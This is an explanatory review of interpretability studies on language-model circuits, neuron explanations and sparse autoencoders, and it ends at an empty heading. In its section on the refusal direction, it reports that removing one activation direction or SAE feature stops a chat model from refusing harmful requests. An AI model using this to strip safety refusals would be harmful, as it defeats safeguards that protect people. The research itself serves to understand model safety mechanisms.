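In lists of 20 groups of three items, position controlled the answers of the small model Gemma-2-2b-it near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. The researchers report a consistent pattern across nine models. An account combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities, and it also worked when the researchers put ordinary text between the groups.

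The models seem to combine mechanisms in changing proportions rather than switch from one to another. An account based on position alone would be incomplete for every item, but most incomplete for those in the middle. That could help explain why Qwen's circuits for the third and fourth items weren't interchangeable with its circuit for the eighth. It doesn't explain the failed exchanges between the first and last items, because the models rely on position at both ends. They may represent "first" and "last" through different connections, but checking this would take a separate experiment.

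### Changes of wording that did and didn't matter

Replacing the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y" was the only change that made transfer fail in both directions in all three models. This is some of the best evidence here for a change of mechanism. But the new prompts also end in "Person" where the originals end in "to", so an ordinary induction head could help by looking up what followed "Person" earlier in the sentence.

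Circuits for sequence completion, in contrast, transferred in every pair of variants. In the simplest variant, the list "David Mary John Sam Rachel" repeats exactly, so the model can continue it by looking up what followed "Sam". In a harder variant, both "Tom" and "Rachel" have followed "Sam", so the model also has to match the names before "Sam". Llama's circuit from the simple lists scored 0.84 on the harder lists, the same as the circuit found on those lists.

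Redwood's simple account of induction failed on web text partly because it described matching only one token. But the circuit found on simple lists already seems to include the connections the model needs to match several. All the prompts were lists of names, so the result doesn't show that the circuit would work in an article or a source file.

The two one-way results in arithmetic are too small to matter, with no shortfall above 0.03. The circuit found on sums in digits scored 1.00 on questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", and the circuit found on those questions scored 0.90 on digits. Yet the two circuits share only about half of their edges. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number found in at least one of the circuits, is 0.35. That is within the range of 0.30 to 0.39 for the IOI circuits with names and letters, which didn't transfer.

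The edge lists of two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way. Comparing edge lists is therefore a poor way to tell whether the model has changed its mechanism.

Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division in GPT-2 small. They scored individual prompts for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing a singular verb after "The book on the table". The resulting circuits fell into two groups, each covering different sentence templates, with almost no edges in common. They argue that researchers may never find a complete circuit for such a task, because people can express it in countless ways. But this evidence is about shared edges, and the arithmetic results show that circuits with quite different edges can still work on each other's prompts.

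*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests transfer on a more natural linguistic distinction, whether a word refers to a living thing. It reports that circuits transferred well to some changed prompts but often failed when both the beginning of the sentence and the expected completions changed. The full models could often still do the task, and new circuits found on the changed prompts were more accurate than the original ones. The paper concludes that the original circuits captured only part of how the models handle animacy.

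### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before averaging their scores. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's set into 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
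4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

As a control, they also found circuits on random groups of the same sizes.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every group contained only one task in all three models. The circuits generally scored high on their own task and near zero on the others, while circuits from random groups scored about equally well on every task. But this is an easy test, because sums, lists of names and sentences about boxes look so different that a program could sort them without looking inside the model.

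The algorithm had more difficulty with variants of one task. It put the variants in different groups for the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. The groups' circuits clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering didn't consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

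The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants in each mixture. Without this number, it typically made ten groups for mixtures of only two or three variants.

Even a perfect division doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms. In Llama, the algorithm separated sums in digits from sums in words without error, although each format's circuit works almost equally well on both. It also put 199 of 200 simple name lists in a group of their own, even though sequence-completion circuits transferred in every pair. The edge scores must therefore reflect differences between prompts that have little effect on which circuit works. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, and a researcher would still have to check whether each group's circuit fails on the other groups.

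### Stability across subtasks

If a model uses the same circuit for every version of a task, it might also be more likely to handle versions that nobody has tested. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) measures how similar a model's circuits are across subtasks. He keeps the average score of every edge on a subtask, rather than selecting the top edges, and calls this list a soft circuit, c. To compare two soft circuits, he ranks the edges in each and calculates Spearman's correlation K between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical.

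A task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, such as by the number of digits or by whether a sum requires carrying. For each division, Sun averages K over pairs of subtasks drawn at random according to how common they are. A model is ε-stable if the lowest of these averages exceeds ε:

min over divisions of average K(c_s, c_s′) > ε

Suppose one division has three equally common subtasks, with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 between them. The definition allows a subtask to be drawn twice, in which case K is 1. The average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or about 0.73. Without these self-comparisons it would be 0.6, so they can inflate scores based on only a few subtasks.

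Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks, with one to eight digits in each number, and measured the soft circuits of Gemma-2-2b. At a threshold of K = 0.6, the circuits fell into roughly five families, including one for problems where the first number is longer and another for problems where the second is longer. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. A model that relied on a + b being equal to b + a should treat the two orders alike.

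The match between circuits and accuracy is suggestive, but Sun doesn't report an overall correlation. Within two of the families, a curve based on the number of digits fits the accuracy with an R² above 0.99, which isn't surprising because each curve has three adjustable parameters and at most eight points to fit. The comparison of circuits with accuracy also comes from one model, and Sun doesn't test whether the soft circuits predict accuracy better than the lengths of the two numbers alone.

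In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged whether statements about sport are plausible. Their accuracy and stability improved when they wrote out their reasoning first. Sun split the prompts at random into five groups, and he notes that this measures how much the soft circuit varies between samples, not whether the model treats different subtasks alike.

Sun's tests on Boolean expressions show why a stability score needs interpretation. Parentheses don't change the answer if an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, but the small model phi-1.5 used measurably different soft circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its performance by 40%. The circuits also differed when expressions included "and" or "or", but performance stayed fairly steady. Sun regards that difference as desirable, because parentheses can change the meaning of such expressions.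 Circuits therefore changed both when the model failed and when it behaved reasonably, and Sun could tell which to expect only because he knew the rules of Boolean logic.

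## Circuits that differ by token frequency but compute the same thing

Some of Sun's Boolean subtasks needed different logical rules, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the same rule throughout. The model always has to copy a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, and the researchers vary only how common the words are. They found different circuits for rare and common words. Most of their further tests count against a separate mechanism for copying rare words, which the lists of edges alone could have suggested.

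### Copying rare and common words

Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The words are in random order, so their meanings don't help, but induction heads can do the task.

The researchers counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and divided the vocabulary into frequency bands. Within a band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase whole words and matched word lengths across bands. This left four bands of 703 words each. A control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

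They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the whole model and tests its connections one at a time. It substitutes each connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the second copy of the five words. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions stays below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The researchers set one threshold per model, using the control condition, and applied it to every band.

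They ran ACDC three times for each condition, with a new sample of words each time. Across five conditions and five models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), this gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copied correctly on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band. Pythia-70M did so on only 30.1% in the rarest band and 67.0% in the most common.

### Signs of specialisation

The table gives the average overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index. It also gives the accuracy of circuits from the two rarer bands on the two more common bands, and of circuits from the more common bands on the rarer ones.

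| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically significant, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects. But the effect is tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and only 0.385 between circuits from repeated searches on the same band. A researcher with only one circuit per band might have attributed the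 low overlap to word frequency.

Common-word circuits are much less accurate on rare words than rare-word circuits are on common ones, but this can happen without any specialisation. Suppose a rare-word circuit scores 82% on rare words and 92% on common ones, while a common-word circuit scores 72% on rare words and 82% on common ones. The transfer scores, 92% and 72%, are 20 points apart because rare words are 10 points harder for both circuits and the rare-word circuit is 10 points better on both kinds of word. The circuits average 82% on their own frequency bands and 82% on each other's, so neither has an advantage on its own band.

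Circuit size probably explains why. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC kept 3.2% of the edges for low-frequency words and 2.5% for the most common ones, and the larger circuits tend to contain most of the smaller ones. A circuit found on common words would then be an incomplete account of how the model copies rare words.

### Whether the extra edges help only their own band

The researchers called the edges that appear in all five conditions the universal core. The core alone recovered 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 13.7% in Pythia-1.4B. They then added a band's own edges to the core and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other four conditions:

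transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band itself

A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the edges help equally in every band, and a value near 0 means that they help only in the band where ACDC found them. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The other models had values between 0.81 and 0.96.

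The paper defines the added edges as those that appear in only one condition, but its numbers don't fit that definition. The gains from adding them match the full gap between the core and each band's complete circuit, yet the paper reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test probably added every edge outside the core, including edges that several bands share. If so, it is much like testing each band's whole circuit on other bands, where Pythia-1.4B's circuits averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 88% on their own bands.

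A second result doesn't have this problem. In the four models above 70M, keeping only edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. The edges that ACDC selected in just one or two conditions therefore contributed almost nothing to accuracy. Edges specific to one condition were also unstable, with 87–93% appearing in only one of the three extractions, compared with 8–19% of the edges in the universal core.

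The types of head fit this too. Previous-token heads were concentrated in the core, and so were induction heads in the larger models. Many of the band-specific edges involved heads with attention sinks or diffuse attention. However, the shared edges aren't a single fixed list, since the sets kept for different bands in Pythia-1.4B had an average overlap of 0.656.

The original band kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. That evidence is weak, because under zero ablation adding the edges raised accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, which left almost no gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A weak preference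 for the original band is still possible.

EAP-IG, which ranks edges by gradients instead of removing them one by one, gave similar results. Its circuits overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60, and their advantage on their own band was at most 4.6 points and sometimes negative.

### Swapping the model's internal state between bands

The researchers also patched activations between bands. They ran a model on a prompt from one band, saved the residual stream at the last position, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. They counted the patch as successful if the model then produced the first prompt's target word. In the four larger models, patching succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and success rates between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

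The swaps give only limited evidence for a shared mechanism, because the figures come from the layer where swapping worked best. That was the last layer in three of the five models and close to the last in the other two. By then, the vector at the last position largely determines the prediction, so inserting it carries over the answer regardless of how the model computed it. The swaps show that the final layers turn this vector into a prediction in the same way for every band, but they don't show whether the earlier layers also perform the same computation.

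The researchers did find a difference in those earlier layers. They decoded the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, and the models settled on their final answer later for rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the delay was about 29% of the model's depth. They don't know the cause. The same heads could produce the same answer more slowly, for instance if their early output were weaker for rare words. Swaps at the middle layers would test this better than swaps near the end.

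### Keeping a whole component or one connection

Anyone who runs a circuit by itself has to decide which connections to keep. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps that connection and ablates the other nine. *Source-level evaluation* keeps all ten, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

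In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core was about 12% accurate at edge level, but its source-level accuracy was 85 percentage points higher. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. The source-level score alone would have made the core seem an almost complete account of copying, although by itself it fails on most prompts.

Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If two circuits use the same heads but connect them differently, source-level evaluation makes them nearly identical by keeping every outgoing connection from those heads, so they score about the same on any text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends edge-level scores for this reason. A source-level score is still appropriate when the account is only about which heads matter. The original test of the IOI circuit kept whole heads, so it is better evidence for the list of heads than for the connections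 between them.

### Two mechanisms that the tests did detect

Tests that find no difference between mechanisms are convincing only if they can detect a difference when there is one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule applies. Under the first rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token that followed it. Under the second, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised during training.

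Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks after the first layer impaired the memorised answers but not copying. The researchers had therefore established that the rules depended on different components before they searched for any circuits. They then applied the same procedure as before to these six models.

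| Experiment | Overlap, repeats of one condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.97 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Pythia-1.4B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Two known rules, average of six models | 0.789 | 0.211 | −0.06 |

With two known rules, the overlap between conditions fell far below the overlap between repeats, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a clear change of mechanism. They are less certain to detect a subtle one, because the two rules, copying and recalling a memorised table, depend on different types of component. Two copying routes that share many of their heads would be much harder to separate. The researchers also say that the control doesn't show whether the method would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in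 a pretrained model.

The agreement experiment tests whether the frequency result extends beyond copying. A model has to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject when a nearer noun differs in number, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers varied the frequency of the nouns and could match word lengths in only three bands.

Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 across the five models, and only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage for the original band (1.9 points). But circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeats from the same band, so there was little apparent specialisation. In Pythia-410M, overlap was higher between bands (0.69) than within a band (0.63). Circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models common-word circuits now transferred better than rare-word ones. The researchers didn't repeat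 the swaps or the source-level comparison for this task.

### Differences the frequency study could miss

The copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for the original band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it can't rule out a smaller one.

ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all positions in the prompt at once. If the model used an edge at the second repeated word in one band and at the fifth in another, both circuits would contain the edge and transfer perfectly despite the difference in position. A separate check found that the positions where shared edges mattered differed more between bands than between repeats, by a very small but statistically significant amount.

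The circuits also consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so they can't show differences in the features used inside a component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Liu and colleagues, who found that the neurons involved in processing rare tokens are coordinated but scattered across shared MLP layers. A block could therefore belong to the circuit for every frequency band even if the model uses different neurons inside it for different bands.

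Token frequency is also only one of the ways in which texts differ. Every prompt consists of lowercase English words in random order, and every model belongs to the Pythia family. Prose and code differ in grammar, layout and long-range dependencies, so models could use separate mechanisms for them even if they copy rare and common words in the same way.

### Heads recur across tasks and neurons vary within them

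Li and Subramani show how much the size of the unit matters. They scored the parts of each model on 1,000 examples per task and took the top 10% for each example as that example's circuit. A task's circuit contained the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with whole heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

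The researchers measured consistency and specificity. *Consistency* is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers zero its own circuit than when they zero another task's circuit. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different measure of how much each part contributes to the output.

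| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity (percentage points) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity (percentage points) | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

MLP blocks make up much of the overlap between the tasks' circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. These shared components may do general work that every task needs, so we learn little about how the model adds from finding them in a circuit for addition.

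The low specificity of whole components may partly reflect the crude ablation. Zeroing several MLP blocks can damage almost any ability, and two circuits will look equally important if zeroing either one reduces accuracy to near zero. The components found only in the addition circuit were an exception, since ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Conversely, not every neuron circuit was specific, since zeroing the one for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

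Whether a model's structure seems to vary with the text can therefore depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a model uses one group of 500 neurons in an MLP block for prose and a completely different 500 in the same block for code. A circuit made of whole blocks would be identical for both, while the neuron circuits would not overlap. A researcher could honestly report either that the model reuses its mechanism or that it switches to another.

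Neither comparison is conclusive by itself, because the shared block may do unrelated things on the two kinds of text, and the neuron circuits may differ no more than the circuits for two prose sentences do. Sparse autoencoder features aren't an obvious middle ground. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

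The scoring method can affect a circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of whole components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing an EAP-IG circuit for prose with a RelP circuit for code would therefore be almost meaningless.

### When many circuits fit equally well

Repeated searches can disagree because the search is noisy or because several answers are equally good. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics for the second case. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers have agreed on. If several incompatible explanations meet them, the explanation is non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't decide between them.

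They tested this on a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logic, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this one network that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found about 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average. They also started from the two algorithms above and looked for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

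The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks may have fewer interpretations. That could help with language models, but no network in the main experiments had only one valid interpretation.

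XOR is easy to get right because it has only four combinations of inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit by adjusting a mask over all the connections, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With either circuit intact and everything else zeroed, GPT-2 produced the right name on every prompt. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

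They conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for IOI that are all active in normal use. The result doesn't establish this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about chance. So the second circuit can't take over when the first is missing. Either it depends on the 96 shared edges, or it works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

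Searching for circuits that give right answers can also turn up one that solves the task in a way the model normally doesn't. Chen and colleagues found a circuit with three edges that chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts. It passes each token through the first MLP block to the values of head 10.7 and then to the output. That head is one of the negative name movers in the original IOI account, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, it would attend equally to every position and suppress the repeated name twice as strongly as the other. That is enough to get most prompts right, but the circuit omits almost everything the full model does to direct its attention.

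Stricter criteria reduce the number of alternative circuits. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064 when the circuits only had to favour the right answer, and 0.340 when they had to match the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

Some of the variation is also arbitrary. ACDC has to test the heads within a layer in some order, and nothing about the model determines that order. When Chen and colleagues changed the order but kept the same threshold, the IOI circuits averaged about 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. EAP, a simpler version of EAP-IG, gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.

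Méloux and colleagues point out that if researchers only want to predict or control a model's behaviour, any circuit that lets them do so may be good enough, even if it isn't unique. But non-identifiability is a serious problem for comparisons between kinds of text. If the same 85 circuits are equally valid on prose and code, a search could return a different one for each even though the model does exactly the same thing on both.

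### What a claim of a separate mechanism requires

A claim that a model uses a separate mechanism for one kind of text therefore needs a transfer test and a repeat-extraction baseline. The repeats show how much circuits vary when the text stays the same, and the transfer test shows whether the remaining difference affects what the circuits can do. For prose and code, the procedure would be:

1. Find several circuits on prose and several on code, using new samples each time but the same unit, scoring method and threshold.
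2. Check whether prose circuits differ more from code circuits than they do from other prose circuits, and do the same for code.
3. Test every circuit on new prose and new code, with edge-level evaluation if the claim is about connections.
4. Compare the loss from changing the kind of text with the loss from moving between samples of the same kind.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three extractions per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can take a lot of compute, since its 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

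Few of the earlier comparisons meet this standard. Wu and colleagues didn't test transfer between their two groups of agreement circuits, and Rai and colleagues didn't include repeated searches in their noise floor.

If circuits fail to transfer between two kinds of text in only one direction, the account may be incomplete, as the common-word circuits were on rare words. Failure in both directions, well beyond the variation between repeats, is much better evidence for separate mechanisms.

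## Features found in one corpus and tested in another

Researchers can list the heads and connections in a circuit without saying what any of them represents. They also try to describe what a single neuron or feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. The description can change with the corpus those passages come from.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The best-known early case is a study of BERT, an older Google language model trained to fill in missing words. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and ranked them by how strongly they activated particular neurons in the last layer.

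In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In online novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have reached a consistent account of the neuron.

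Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this was by showing people sets of ten sentences and asking whether the sentences had anything in common. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted combination of all the neurons), and the rest were drawn at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

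| Type of set | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten examples for a neuron or direction is poor evidence that the model uses it to represent that pattern.

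Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That figure is less certain than the others because the published results cover only 25 sets for 25 neurons, or about one corpus each, and it's unclear which sets the average is based on. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

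A neuron with one fixed function can lead to different descriptions in different corpora. Suppose its activation gets 3 points for a quoted title, 2 for an opening date and 1 for a character handling an object. Its strongest activations would be on questions about songs on Quora, on sentences with dates in encyclopaedia passages that rarely quote titles, and on pockets and briefcases in novels with neither quoted titles nor opening dates. Each description would be true but would cover only part of the function.

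The corpora differ enough for this to happen. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's vector for the sentence. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the same neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any of the ten from the other.

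They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics, for example.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction is meaningful only in the region where one corpus's sentences lie.
- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but there is no direction in which they become steadily more common.

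To look for the first two, they sorted each corpus's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. They recorded a link between the neuron and a token if the count rose or fell steadily across all five groups, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. In any one corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs were linked, but only 1.9% were linked in all four, still far more than chance would give. Global directions therefore seem to exist, but most of the links were specific to some corpora. The tokens with the most links across all four corpora were mainly punctuation and words such as "can", "is" and "are", which may reflect style more than subject.

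Local concepts help explain why the top ten sentences had something in common. For neurons that people judged meaningful, the top sentences were about as similar to each other as each was to its nearest neighbours in BERT's space. A neuron's most extreme sentences may come from one cluster, so a reader sees that cluster's subject. A few unusual sentences also recurred across neurons, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of Quora sentences.

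### What the top examples leave out

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that even a real concept direction would be hard to recognise from the sentences that activate it most strongly, because a sentence usually involves several concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows more general problems with looking only at the strongest activations.

Researchers often score a description of a neuron by the share of the neuron's most activating inputs that fit the description. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet" because the score leaves out the animals on which the neuron is inactive. The Jaccard index between the active inputs and those that fit the description gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

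They turned this into a test for 18 scoring methods. They took the correct description of a neuron and applied it to random extra inputs until it covered about twice as many, which should make a sound score fall. The score based only on top activations didn't fall noticeably for any neuron, in either language or vision models. Adding a few random inputs to the top ones didn't reliably fix this, since a correlation computed on such a mixture fell for only 60% of neurons. The correlation computed over all inputs passed the test.

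For neuron 221, "begins with a date" might fit all ten top Wikipedia sentences and also thousands of others that barely activate it. Scoring the description on every Wikipedia sentence would reveal this. It wouldn't reveal that questions about songs activate the neuron in another corpus, because the score covers only Wikipedia. Researchers therefore need to include inactive examples in the score and test the description on more than one corpus.

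### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Researchers use text both to train an SAE and to describe its features, so the choice of corpus can affect both which features they find and how they interpret them.

An SAE takes a vector of activations x from the model and converts it into a longer list of feature activations h, most of which are zero. It then uses h to rebuild the original vector. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations:

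h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, and the SAE adds up the directions of the active features, scaled by their activations, to get x̂. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, which penalises the SAE for using many features at once. A newer type, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest feature activations and needs no penalty. *Position* (2025) explains that both types limit the number of active features because a whole dataset may cover a huge range of concepts while a single sentence involves very few.

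The loss is an average over the training text, and the number of features is fixed, so common concepts are more likely to get their own features. Suppose that giving a concept its own feature lowers the loss by 3 on every token where the concept occurs. The feature lowers the average loss by 0.003 if the concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.00003 if it occurs once in 100,000. In the second case, a feature for almost any more common concept would lower the average loss more. In another corpus, the same concept might occur once in 500 tokens, and a feature for it would lower the average loss by 0.006.

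The loss also doesn't measure what the model does with the activations. A concept that is rare in the training text can still determine how the model behaves when that concept comes up. SVD had a similar weakness in Friedman and colleagues' simplified models.

### Finding the refusal direction with web text and with chat

Refusal is a good test of this because researchers already know roughly what an SAE should find. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and earlier work found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Removing the direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

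In 2024, a group of researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with half a billion parameters. One SAE used the Pile, which includes a lot of web text. The other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text, and the researchers put both corpora into the model's chat format. They tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

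| Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

"Loss recovered" compares the effect of replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction to the effect of replacing them with zeros. A score of 100% would mean the reconstruction doesn't worsen the model's predictions. Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but the differences were modest. A researcher who saw only the 95.1% might have concluded that the Pile SAE was good enough for chat.

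The gap between the two SAEs was much larger for the refusal direction. The researchers calculated this direction as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, using 64 pairs. One feature from the chat SAE reconstructed it better than 32 features from the Pile SAE.

The features also differed. The chat SAE's most important feature for refusal was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The Pile SAE's most important feature was often active at the end of the chatbot's own answers, and its second most important was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers then removed a single feature's direction from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the best chat feature reduced refusals slightly more than removing the original refusal direction did. Removing the best Pile feature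 was less effective. That feature seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, since it was often active on words like "bomb".

The same model was used throughout, and it had the refusal direction whichever SAE the researchers used, so the Pile SAE was an incomplete account of the model. The researchers suggest that this SAE learned features for the broader concept of harm because harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than other text about harm. They didn't test whether a much larger SAE trained on the Pile would have found the narrower concept.

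They called their results preliminary. They used one small model and trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so chance differences in training could have contributed. This is less likely because an SAE trained on chat text with the base model (Qwen before chat training) also rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model itself. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice of model for rebuilding this direction.

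### Recognising questions that have no answer

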